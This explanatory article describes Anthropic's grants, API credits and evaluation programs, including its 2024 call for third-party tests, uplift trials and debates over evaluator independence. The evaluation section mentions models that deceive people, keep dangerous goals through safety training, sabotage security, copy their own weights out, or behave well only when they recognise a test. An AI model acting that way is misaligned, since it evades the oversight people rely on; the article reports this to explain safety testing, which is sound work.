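# Anthropic's grants and API credits for outside researchers

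## What Anthropic gives outside researchers: cash, credits and access

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It develops Claude, a family of language models that read text and write replies, and that can also carry out longer jobs such as writing software or working through a dataset. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Customers use Claude either through a subscription to a chat application or through the API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send text to Claude and get answers back. API customers pay according to how much they use.

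Since 2024 the company has also run programs that support outside economists, biologists, AI safety researchers and others, with amounts ranging from tens of thousands of dollars for one project to $200 million for a fund. Some of this support is cash, and some is free use of Claude, which can't pay a research assistant the way a $50,000 grant can. A $50,000 allowance of Claude use also probably costs Anthropic a good deal less than $50,000 to provide.

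### The forms of support

A cash grant gives the recipient the most freedom. An economist can spend it on survey payments, data, an assistant's wages or a rival company's model. Anthropic reports offering grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for empirical research on AI's economic effects in its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments. But cash can't buy what Anthropic doesn't sell, such as access to an unreleased model or the company's records of how people use Claude.

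API credits are a prepaid balance that a researcher can spend only on Anthropic's models. They suit work that needs many model calls, such as sorting a hundred thousand documents or asking Claude the same question in thousands of variations. Scientists use Claude to generate hypotheses, design experiments and analyse complex data, according to Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026). But credits cannot pay for staff, laboratory supplies or the same test on another developer's model. The last limit is a particular problem for safety researchers, who usually want to know whether a fault in one company's model also appears in others.

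Free or cheap subscriptions give a named person a seat in the Claude application. They require no programming, so they suit a scientist who wants daily help with reading, coding or analysis. Each plan has a usage limit, which makes them a poor fit for large automated experiments. For its team plan for scientists, Anthropic requires a principal investigator (the head of a laboratory or research project) or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution, who can then add the lab's other researchers. A lab that needs more usage than the plan allows can also apply for API credits.

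Access to unreleased models is much rarer. Anthropic reserves it for a very limited number of partnerships that test models before release, and an award of credits does not include it. This access lets outsiders look for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour while the developer can still change the model or hold it back. Anthropic says the organisations that have tested its models include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, an independent evaluator.

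Outside researchers also can't normally buy usage data. They can read the analyses that AI companies publish, which often address the companies' own questions, or work with public datasets, which lean towards casual use. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside research institutions designed and ran their own studies of Claude usage. They used the same tool as Anthropic's own teams, Anthropic Insights, which is built to protect users' privacy.

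Under a paid contract, Anthropic commissions outside specialists to test its models for breaches of its rules, and passes the results to the teams that adjust the models and build their safeguards. Anthropic says, for example, that it updated its detection systems and rules using advice on the signs of grooming from Thorn, a child safety organisation. The specialists' work directly affects a product, but they don't choose the question. The distinction between contracts and grants isn't sharp, since a funder can also advertise for exactly the research it wants.

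The Anthropic Fellows Program combines funding with mentorship, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of these forms. Fellows investigate some of Anthropic's highest-priority safety questions under its mentors, which makes the program closer to a temporary research post than to a grant. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship.

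### How credits run down

Anthropic charges for text by the token. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Anthropic's *Pricing* has some typical sizes: about 2,500 tokens for an average web page and about 125,000 for a research paper in PDF form. Input tokens are everything the researcher sends, including instructions and attached documents. Output tokens are what the model writes, and they cost more. One request with its reply is a call, and the number of calls that an award will cover is:

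number of model calls = credit ÷ (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The token counts here are those of a single call, and the prices are per token.

For example, a researcher with a $20,000 award might use Claude Opus 5.5, which in November 2026 had a list price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Each call might send 10,000 tokens, about four web pages, and receive a 2,000-token reply.

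- Input: 10,000 × $4 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.04
- Output: 2,000 × $20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.04
- Cost of one call: $0.08
- Calls covered: $20,000 ÷ $0.08 = 250,000

How much work the award covers depends heavily on the task. If each call sends a whole research paper and the reply stays at 2,000 tokens, a call costs $0.54 and the award covers about 37,000 papers, which is still more than most research teams would want to read. But a project in which Claude works through many steps can use up a balance quickly, because the program usually resends the earlier steps with each new request.

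Two discounts can increase the number of calls the award covers. Anthropic halves both prices for batch jobs, where researchers submit many requests together and wait for the results, so the award covers 500,000 calls instead of 250,000. It also discounts text that a program sends repeatedly. On Opus 5.5, rereading stored text costs a twentieth of the normal input price. If 8,000 of the 10,000 input tokens are the same instructions every time, a call costs about $0.05 instead of $0.08, and the award covers roughly 400,000 calls, ignoring the small charge for storing the text.

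Prices also change between generations of models. Claude Opus 4, an older model, costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, so the same $20,000 covers about 67,000 of the example calls. Newer Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens, but even allowing for that, Opus 5.5 handles about 192,000 calls of the same length in words, nearly three times as many. So two awards of the same dollar amount can pay for very different amounts of research, depending on when the recipient spends them and on which model.

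### Face value and cost

The face value of an API credit is what a customer would pay for the same use at list price. The credit's cost to Anthropic is mainly the computing needed to answer the calls. List prices normally also have to cover salaries, the training of the next model, and the profit the company hopes to make, so face value tends to overstate what the credit costs Anthropic.

The price list gives a rough check on what the credits cost Anthropic. A batch customer would pay $10,000 for the 250,000 calls in the example, so unless Anthropic sells batch work at a loss, serving those calls costs it at most $10,000, half the award's face value. Calls that need an immediate answer may cost more to serve, since batch jobs can presumably wait for machines that would otherwise be idle. Still, Anthropic also negotiates volume discounts case by case and mentions possible discounts for academic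 research, so many paying customers may pay less than list price. Credits that a recipient never spends cost Anthropic almost nothing.

The credits' true cost to Anthropic comes closer to face value in two cases. If Anthropic's computers are already full, a free call displaces a paid one, and the company loses that sale. It also loses a sale if the researcher would have bought the usage anyway. Outsiders can't tell how often either happens, and the price list doesn't give the cost of serving a call. The public evidence supports little more than the estimate that credits cost Anthropic less than face value, perhaps much less.

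The recipient may value credits below face value too. If a laboratory would have spent $3,000 of its own money on Claude and receives $20,000 in credits, it saves only $3,000. The other $17,000 pays for experiments it had not thought worth the price.

Totals that combine cash and credits are hard to interpret, because a mostly cash commitment would be a much larger gift than a mostly credit one of the same stated value. For example, Anthropic has a four-year, $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation covering health, education and economic mobility, which is separate from the research fund of the same size. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes the commitment as a combination of grant funding, Claude credits and technical support, but doesn't say how much of each it includes.

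### Research access before the large programs

Anthropic supported outside research before it offered grants. According to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company began giving selected researchers access to Claude in 2022, before the model was on sale. They worked on safety or on AI's effects on society. Anthropic's support then consisted only of access, which researchers could not buy. Once Claude went on sale, anyone who could pay for usage could study it, so researchers needed money rather than access.

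In 2024, researchers in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, could apply by email. Anthropic asked for their institution and role, any LinkedIn, GitHub and Google Scholar profiles, two or three sentences about their research plan, and links to their most relevant alignment research. It promised to reply within a few business days. The application was short, but the request for earlier work must have favoured people already in the field.

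The External Researcher Access Program made this support more regular. It gives free API credits for research on AI safety and alignment, and Anthropic says it is meant to lower the barrier to entry for work on topics the company considers a high priority. Applicants fill in a form about their team and project. Anthropic reports in *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* that it receives thousands of applications a month and evaluates them on the first Monday of each month. A researcher who just misses that date waits about four weeks for the next round, compared with a few days by the email route.

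Researchers can use Claude without the program. Anthropic invites researchers from all disciplines to buy API credits for their studies, and opening an account requires no prior approval. The program removes the cost of those credits, which matters most to students and small groups without a computing budget.

Anthropic offers no nonpublic or experimental models through the program, so participants study the models that paying customers already use. This matters more to safety researchers than it would to most scientists, because the program doesn't let them examine a model before release, when a finding could still delay the launch.

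Researchers who receive credits must still follow the Usage Policy, Anthropic's rules on what customers may do with Claude. Testing whether Claude will help with a crime requires asking it to, and such requests can look just like misuse. Under the policy, Anthropic may warn users it suspects of a violation, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. Automatic safeguards may also block an answer, although a block does not necessarily mean that the user has broken the rules. Anthropic loosens the safeguards for some sensitive work through separate application schemes, such as its Cyber Verification Program for security professionals. A safety researcher in one of those fields may therefore need one approval for the credits and another for the experiment.

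Outside critics had described this problem across the industry. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, published a policy brief on independent testing that called AI companies' practices inconsistent, opaque and burdensome. According to the brief, good-faith researchers had to either wait for approval from unresponsive access programs or risk breaking company policy and losing their accounts. The brief covers several companies and describes conditions at the time of the underlying study, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats applicants today. The problem remains in any program that gives researchers credits without also protecting the research they do with them.

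The External Researcher Access Program still seems to be open. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated on July 23, 2026, lists the program and mentions free Claude credits for researchers advancing AI research. This is reasonable but not strong evidence, because the August 2025 edition used the same wording, and Anthropic may have kept it without checking whether applications still get an answer.

### The programs that followed

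The larger programs date from 2024 onwards:

- **July 2024:** a call for third-party evaluations, which are tests of AI models that an organisation other than the developer builds or runs.
- **May 2025:** AI for Science, through which Anthropic gives API credits to scientists.
- **June 2025:** the Economic Futures Program, which includes research awards.
- **June 2026:** the Economic Futures Research Fund.
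- **July 20, 2026:** a call for projects on rare genetic diseases, which Anthropic (2026) opened within AI for Science.
- **August 27, 2026:** free and low-cost Claude seats for scientists.
- **October 28, 2026:** the extension of AI for Science to foundations and research institutions.

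## The 2024 call to fund third-party model evaluations

On July 1, 2024, Anthropic offered to pay outside organisations to build tests of what advanced AI models can do and how much harm they could cause. It explained in *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* that good safety tests are hard to make and that demand for them was growing faster than supply.

An evaluation needs a set of tasks, a way to run a model on them and a rule for scoring the results. Almost anyone who knows school algebra can write a decent test of it, but testing whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus requires expertise in virology, programming and the odd ways models fail, and few people have more than one of these.

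Before the 2024 call, Anthropic had used outside testers that it chose itself. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, had tested its systems, and Anthropic had also hired a contractor with national security expertise, according to its *Red teaming and model evaluations*. The 2024 call let any organisation propose a test, and Anthropic hoped that the whole field would use the results.

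Other funders saw the same shortage. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, later issued a call for proposals, *Capability evaluations are not on track*, which cites a warning in the International AI Safety Report 2025 that companies deploy models faster than anyone can evaluate their risks. Coefficient Giving supports a lot of AI safety work, so it isn't a detached observer, but unlike Anthropic, it had no product to test. Anthropic also had a policy that depended on tests, most of which didn't exist yet.

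### The Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024

Anthropic published the first version of that policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In it, the company promised to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready in time. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), an idea Anthropic borrowed from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs.

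- **ASL-1:** systems with no meaningful risk of causing a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess.
- **ASL-2:** models that show early signs of dangerous abilities, but whose help is too unreliable, or too close to what a search engine offers, to add much risk. Anthropic placed its own models here in July 2024.
- **ASL-3:** models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that have some low-level ability to act on their own.
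- **ASL-4 and above:** levels that Anthropic had only sketched, because it thought them too far from the models of the day.

Each level had its own requirements. For an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by capable criminals, and show that determined testers couldn't get the released product to help them cause a catastrophe. To detect when a model was approaching the next level, Anthropic had to test it during training, each time the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold, and at least every three months.

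A test result could therefore cost Anthropic a lot of money. A harmless model would trigger months of security work if the test was too easy, and Anthropic would release a dangerous model with ASL-2 protections if the test was too hard or measured the wrong thing. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and now sets out its assessments in regular Risk Reports with early warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines one of these reports, from August 2026.

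### Tests for the AI Safety Levels

Anthropic listed three priority areas in the call. The first, which it described in the most detail, was tests that would help it place models on the AI Safety Level (ASL) scale.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could help with, or carry out, attacks at the level of sophisticated hackers. In such an attack, the hacker finds a flaw in some software, writes code that exploits it, then moves from the first machine to others on the same network. Anthropic suggested new "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. It thought existing challenges were often too simple, or had solutions online that a model might have memorised.

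On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Anthropic asked whether a model could make a novice or an expert much better at creating a known threat, or could design a new threat worse than the known ones. Applicants had to think about bottlenecks, the steps that stop people from succeeding. For example, if the hard part is the laboratory work, a model that explains textbook biology well adds little danger.

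Model autonomy covered what a model might do without a person directing it. Anthropic wanted tests that compare a model's AI research with that of junior, median and expert research engineers, and tests of whether a model could obtain money and computing power or copy its own weights out of the company. AI research proved a good choice of topic, since in November 2026 METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

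Anthropic published little detail about other national security risks because the subject is sensitive. It asked applicants to describe who might misuse a model and how, and to connect each scenario to something they could measure.

For evaluations of social manipulation, Anthropic asked applicants for a theory of how this ability would raise real harm above its present level, and for a way to separate the model's contribution from other causes. Propaganda and fraud existed long before language models, so showing that a model can write a persuasive lie doesn't establish that the world has become more dangerous.

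The last topic was misalignment. Anthropic's own research had shown that models can, under some circumstances, learn dangerous goals, keep them through safety training and deceive people about what they are doing. The company wanted tests that would detect a future model sabotaging an organisation's security or persuading employees to do so. Such tests are hard to build because a model that can deceive its users might also behave well whenever it recognises a test.

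### Science, refusals and social effects

Beyond the safety levels, Anthropic wanted to fund tens of thousands of new science questions and tasks hard enough to challenge graduate students. It called GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions that people struggle to answer even with a search engine, a good foundation with room for growth. The abilities it wanted to test included combining findings from many papers, forming new hypotheses, running a research project from start to finish, and working out why an experiment had failed. It also wanted to test tacit knowledge, which people pick up only by working beside someone in a laboratory.

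A test like this can warn that a model is getting close to expert ability in a dangerous field, and it can also show customers that the model is good at science. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024) opens with the second use, claiming that Anthropic wanted to prove its models were the best in the business. That is a reporter's interpretation, and most of the call concerns danger rather than sales, but the interpretation fits the science questions better than the rest of the call.

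Anthropic also asked for tests of classifiers, the separate programs that check a model's output for harmful content. A classifier can fail by missing a recipe for a weapon, or by blocking a nurse who asks about a toxic dose. The hard cases involve dual-use information, which is useful to both legitimate researchers and attackers. Better tests would make Claude safer and less frustrating for paying users.

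Anthropic also made two requests that had little to do with catastrophe. It wanted capability tests in more languages, because most of the world's languages had none. It also wanted tests that examined social effects, such as discrimination, emotional attachment to a chatbot, over-reliance and economic disruption, in more depth than a simple score allows.

### Tools for people who build tests

The third funding area was tools for making evaluations. Anthropic had found that very few people have deep knowledge of a subject as well as programming and AI experience. It therefore offered to fund platforms on which, say, a chemist who can't code could write a test, run it on a model, check whether it measures anything useful, and export it in a standard format.

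Anthropic also wanted better ways to use models as graders. A model can mark a hundred thousand essays on laboratory technique, far more than a person could, but somebody has to check its marking first. It proposed large collections of questions, each with several sample answers, a correct score for every answer and the rubric behind the scores. A developer could then have a model mark the answers and count how often it agrees with the experts' scores.

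The remaining request was for help with uplift trials. Anthropic wanted to fund pools of motivated participants and software for running and analysing the trials, so that it could regularly hold trials with thousands of people.

### How an uplift trial works

Most evaluations test what a model can do alone, while an uplift trial measures how much better people do with the model than without it. This is closer to what the RSP was about, because ASL-3 concerned the increase in risk over search engines and textbooks, which a model's correct answers alone can't show.

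Suppose researchers recruit 200 people with basic training in biology and ask them to write a plan for growing and purifying a harmless microbe, as a stand-in for a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assign 100 to a control group, which may use the internet and textbooks. The other 100 may also use the model. Everyone gets two days and the same payment for good work. Experts then mark the plans without knowing who wrote them, and pass those with no serious error.

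Say that 20 people pass in the control group and 35 pass in the group with the model.

- Pass rate without the model: 20 ÷ 100 = 20%
- Pass rate with the model: 35 ÷ 100 = 35%
- Absolute uplift: 35% − 20% = 15 percentage points
- Relative uplift: 35% ÷ 20% = 1.75 times

Without the control group, a reader might credit the model with all 35 passes, when about 20 of those people would probably have passed anyway. Random assignment matters too, because if people could choose their group, the keener ones might all pick the model, and the trial would partly measure keenness.

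Chance still affects the result, because another 200 people would give somewhat different numbers. The usual estimate of this uncertainty is the standard error of the difference:

standard error = √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.062

About 95% of the time, the true uplift lies within roughly two standard errors of the measured one. Here that range is 3 to 27 percentage points, which could be a small nuisance or a large danger. Trials with thousands of participants are useful because they narrow the range. With 1,000 people in each group and the same pass rates, it would be 11 to 19 points.

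A trial with many participants can still mislead if it is badly run. If half the people in the model group barely use the model, they will pass at the control group's rate of 20%, so the other half must pass at 50% for the whole group to reach 35%. The model's real uplift for someone who uses it is then 30 points, twice the 15 points measured in the trial, and a determined attacker would presumably use it. This is why Anthropic wanted participants who are motivated to finish the task. People in the control group can also distort the result by secretly using another chatbot.

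The choice of task matters at least as much. If only one good plan in ten would work in a real laboratory, the chance of success rises from 2% to 3.5%. The relative uplift is the same, but the absolute uplift is only 1.5 percentage points. However, if the model also helps people fix failed experiments, a trial that only tests written plans won't measure that help and will understate the danger.

Anthropic has run small trials of this type itself. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4 (the report published with the model), Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with Claude as well. Plans by people who had Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the control group's. Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections, and applied them in May 2025 as a precaution.

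### What Anthropic wanted in a good evaluation

Anthropic published ten qualities of a good evaluation, which it said it had learned by trial and error. The most demanding was a realistic link to harm. If a model scores highly on a safety test, experts should believe that the model could cause a major incident. Anthropic admitted that this had rarely happened. Usually a model scored highly, and experts then decided that the score on that version of the test was not a major concern.

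One innocent explanation for this is that early tests often measured knowledge, and knowing about pathogens is very different from being able to make one. But the same habit would also let a developer raise the threshold for concern every time its model reached it. An outsider can only tell the two apart if the test's designers say beforehand which score would worry them.

The tasks also had to be difficult enough to test the abilities that Anthropic associated with ASL-3 or ASL-4, or performance at the level of a human expert. Anthropic wanted subject experts to write or review the questions, and it recommended giving human experts the same test. A model's score of 60% could be alarming if specialists score 40%, but less concerning if they score 95%.

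The test also had to be absent from the model's training data, or a high score might reflect memorization. This can conflict with another quality on the list, documentation good enough for others to reproduce the test, because once all the questions are public, they can end up in the next model's training data. Test builders often compromise by publishing the method and a few sample questions and keeping the rest private, but then outsiders have to trust whoever holds the private questions.

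Other things being equal, Anthropic preferred tests with 1,000 or 10,000 questions to tests with 100. If a model gets about half the answers right, chance alone can move its score by about 10 percentage points on 100 questions, 3 on 1,000 and 1 on 10,000. Anthropic still welcomed small, high-quality tests, which is sensible because writing thousands of realistic tasks is impractical in some areas, such as network break-ins.

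Anthropic also advised that a test should run automatically with little setup, because a developer may have to repeat it on many versions of a model. The test should go beyond multiple choice where possible, for example by checking whether a program works. Anthropic recommended existing technical standards, including Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK government's AI institute, and METR's format for tasks. It told builders to write one to five questions, run a model on them and read what it did before writing hundreds more. Often they would find that the test was too easy or did not measure what they intended.

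### How Anthropic chose and advised applicants

Applicants filled in a form, and Anthropic's own team reviewed proposals as they arrived, without a fixed deadline. The team contacted those it had selected to discuss next steps. Anthropic named no outside reviewers. The ten qualities give a fair idea of what it was looking for, but it didn't say how it would weigh them, or whether an excellent test of chatbot dependence could be chosen over an ordinary test of cyberattacks.

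Anthropic didn't announce a total budget, the number of awards, or a minimum or maximum award. It said only that it had a range of funding options to suit each project's needs and stage. A small team therefore couldn't tell whether to ask for $20,000 or $2 million, and outsiders had no promised amount to compare with what Anthropic later spent.

Selected applicants could talk directly to Anthropic's specialists, including the Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in new models, the Finetuning team, which shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training, and Trust & Safety, which deals with misuse. Anthropic said a test usually needs several rounds of improvement, and this advice may have helped a chemist new to AI as much as the money did. The drawback is that people who train the model learn about the test while applicants are still developing it, and may influence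 what it measures.

A later Anthropic call, apparently from the summer of 2026, has much clearer terms. It sought tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing, stated a total of $5 million, set a deadline of September 21 and promised to tell applicants by October 5 whether Anthropic wanted a full proposal. Anthropic said that recipients would work fully independently and publish their tests as open source. It also published guidance on what it considers a rigorous test, so it still influences what the field counts as good work. Readers can at least compare the results with what Anthropic promised.

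### What came of the call

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a list of recipients or the amount it spent. The main source is therefore the recipients themselves, since researchers normally name their funders in their papers. No well-known benchmark seems to have been linked to the call this way. Some projects may well have received money and produced useful tests, including private ones that Anthropic uses and never describes in full, but the public can't connect them to the call.

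Anthropic's system cards report results on some tests that outsiders built, such as a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in the card for Claude Opus 4. A test's appearance in a card shows that Anthropic found it useful, but it doesn't show who paid for it, because Anthropic can also buy tests under contract or download free ones. Papers whose authors only ran their tests on Claude are even weaker evidence of funding from the call, since anyone with an account can do that and the researchers may have used free API credits from a different program.

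It is impossible to say whether the call eased the shortage of safety tests that prompted it. The supply has grown since 2024, but governments, philanthropists and other AI companies were also paying for tests.

### The objection to a developer paying for its own tests

An obvious worry at the launch was that Anthropic would pay for tests of its own products, using its own definitions of risk. In *Anthropic to fund the creation of more reliable AI benchmarks*, a short report for the news site BTW, Lin warned that the company's commercial interests might affect the impartiality of the projects it funded. Lin added that some experts thought talk of "catastrophic" and "deceptive" AI could distract from more pressing regulatory questions, but didn't name the experts or give an example of a biased test.

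The possibility of bias is still worth taking seriously because Anthropic had a commercial motive to prefer tests on which its models score low. Under the RSP, a high score on a test of dangerous abilities could bring the company extra costs and delay a release. Anthropic could fund applicants who set a high bar for danger and turn down those who set a low one, and each decision would look like a reasonable judgment about quality.

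The complaint about definitions is strongest for the ASL tests, because Anthropic wrote the levels that applicants had to measure. It is weaker for the rest of the call, which included discrimination, dependence and economic effects. Critics of the focus on catastrophic risk usually want companies to study present-day harms like these. A list of recipients would also have shown whether Anthropic gave those topics much money.

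Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the objection directly. In the call, it said that it meant to raise the standard of the whole field and provide tools that everyone could use. The application terms gave this some support, since they let people who built a test distribute or sell it, according to The Stack, a technology news site. This is a real protection, because a rival or a government could run the same test on Claude, and people who built a test with a silly definition of danger would be embarrassed in public. However, it doesn't help with the tests that Anthropic declined to fund.

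A few months earlier, Anthropic had conceded in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) that testing under its own scaling policy was not enough, because it relied on a company governing itself, and had argued that the industry needed a wider system of outside tests. But a developer that pays for its outside tests is still partly governing itself, and evaluators disagree about whether to take such money.

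### Evaluators' rules on developers' money

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, has some of the strictest funding rules. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and relies mainly on donations, with a small income from a contract with the European AI Office. It can't accept gifts made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. But it does use "significant free tokens" from the companies for evaluations, research and engineering.

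METR's rule on gifts from AI companies' employees used to be looser. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained in an earlier fundraising post that METR took no payment from AI companies for running evaluations but accepted donations from some of their employees, provided that the donors weren't senior decision-makers and that such gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR already had free use of models at the time. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier METR statement, also mentions credits and special access from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and explains that METR had no formal agreement to audit any of them.

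METR's distinction makes some sense. METR pays its staff from other money, so an angry developer can't put them out of work by withdrawing credits. And a group that tests Claude has to use Claude, whoever pays for it. But METR also uses the tokens for general research and engineering, for which it could buy from someone else or do without. If a developer stopped providing them, METR would have to raise more money or do less work, so it still depends on the developer somewhat, though less than if it relied on the developer's grants.

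Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, takes nearly the opposite approach and generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price, because it believes a healthy testing industry should charge for its work as older industries do. It refuses payment that depends on the result. It also refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off tests of that company.

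Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* relies more on disclosure. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI, may take money from developers and their employees, including payment for evaluations, as long as the funder gets no editorial control. It promises to publish the share of its revenue that comes from these sources. It may also accept free computing credits if it discloses them. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves, and it had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

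A cash grant under the 2024 call would have broken METR's record of taking nothing from AI companies. Apollo's rule seems to bar it from accepting a grant from Anthropic while it tests or expects to test Claude, but would let it sell Anthropic a test under a contract. Transluce could have accepted either a grant or a contract and reported it. The most experienced evaluators were therefore not always the best placed to apply, which may have favoured universities and newcomers.

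Some critics think these rules address too little. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and through staff who move back and forth. Transluce follows AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman found that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

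His best point is that evaluators who publish a harsh report may not be invited to test the next model, and no rule about money changes that. Even a nonprofit that accepts no money or API credits from a developer could have good reason to stay on friendly terms with it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, made a similar argument about METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared this with accountancy, where living with or dating someone at the audited company would normally disqualify an auditor. He also objected that METR has only the authority over Anthropic that Anthropic chooses to give it. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators had also come under political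 attack for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good and has funded much AI safety work.

METR's reports on Anthropic from November 2026 are some evidence against the harshest version of this view. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would be unlikely to announce that the host may have missed its own warning threshold. The reports also show how the terms of access can limit an evaluator that takes no money. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that this had happened and freely share its main conclusions on risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning behind those conclusions on trust.

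### The Accenture agreement

By then Anthropic had begun to pay for outside evaluation on a far larger scale. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. On September 18 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, which matches the total size of its Economic Futures Research Fund. The investment is only an expectation, though, and "building capacity" could cover training and software as well as fees to Accenture.

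Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its staff will test Claude for dangerous behaviour, assess whether the model's aims match what Anthropic intends, and try to get past its safeguards. Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and question employees. A team that tests only the finished model would struggle to discover, for example, that managers had ignored an engineer's warning.

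A contract like Accenture's usually gives the payer more control than a grant does. A university team with a grant from the 2024 call would propose and build its own test and, under the terms The Stack reported, be free to distribute it. If the test made Claude look bad, Anthropic could decline to fund the team again but couldn't tell it what to conclude. Accenture supplies a service, and the client normally has a say in the scope of the work, can decline to renew the contract, and may limit what the supplier publishes. In return, the evaluators see things that no grant recipient would, and the contract lets Anthropic require them to keep its secrets.

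Accenture's freedom will depend on terms that were unsettled at the announcement. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings, and no settled system for paying them. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will fund the work directly, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better. In a pool, which nobody has set up yet, several developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would choose the evaluator, so a company couldn't dismiss one it disliked.

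Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use the model (Anthropic, 2025). According to Stanciuc, Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A report that Claude is unsafe would be bad for Accenture consultants who had recently advised clients to adopt it.

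In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. That standard makes Anthropic's funding of evaluations awkward. The update names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Accenture has a fair case that it is financially independent, because its revenue is around $70 billion a year and even $200 million from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of that. The same sum would dwarf the budget of any nonprofit evaluator. The case is weaker for the Accenture partners and staff whose careers now depend on selling Claude, and the share of group revenue is probably the wrong measure for them.

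## AI for Science: free API credits from May 2025

On May 5, 2025, Anthropic began offering scientists free API credits through a program called AI for Science. Anthropic said it wanted to speed up scientific discovery, especially in biology and the life sciences.

The launch announcement linked the program to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay Dario Amodei published in October 2024. Amodei imagined a "compressed 21st century", in which AI brings about decades of scientific progress in a few years. Much of the essay is about biology, medicine and neuroscience, and Amodei had in mind AI systems that could do a biologist's whole job, including deciding which experiments to run. A few thousand dollars of Claude use a month is a small step towards that, but the essay helps explain why the program prioritized complex biological systems, genetic data, farm productivity and drug discovery, especially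 for the diseases that do the most harm worldwide.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in this field. In October 2025, it launched Claude for Life Sciences, which connects Claude to platforms that many biologists already use, such as PubMed and Benchling (Tech Brew, 2025).

### The terms

Successful applicants received up to $20,000 in credits for a six-month period. Recipients could use them only on the API, not in the Claude web application, and only for the standard models available to any customer. The credits didn't cover fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own data.

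Anthropic originally limited each award to $20,000 in API credits for the full six months, according to its help page. VOI's *Anthropic Launches AI For Science Program*, a news report on the official rules at launch, and UBC's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025), a notice for researchers at the University of British Columbia, give the same maximum. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* mistakenly put it at $20,000 per month, or $120,000 over six months. The Decoder may have misread the rules, under which Anthropic chose recipients once a month. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised the maximum to $50,000 per project, and the rules no longer stated an amount.

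A $20,000 award spread over six months is about $3,300 a month. That is plenty for a literature review, but a team running long automated analyses could have used it up much sooner.

### How an application worked

The program is for researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions. Under the August 2026 version of Anthropic's official rules, applicants must be adults and have any consent their institution requires. Anthropic recommends that large groups submit one application and share the credits from one account.

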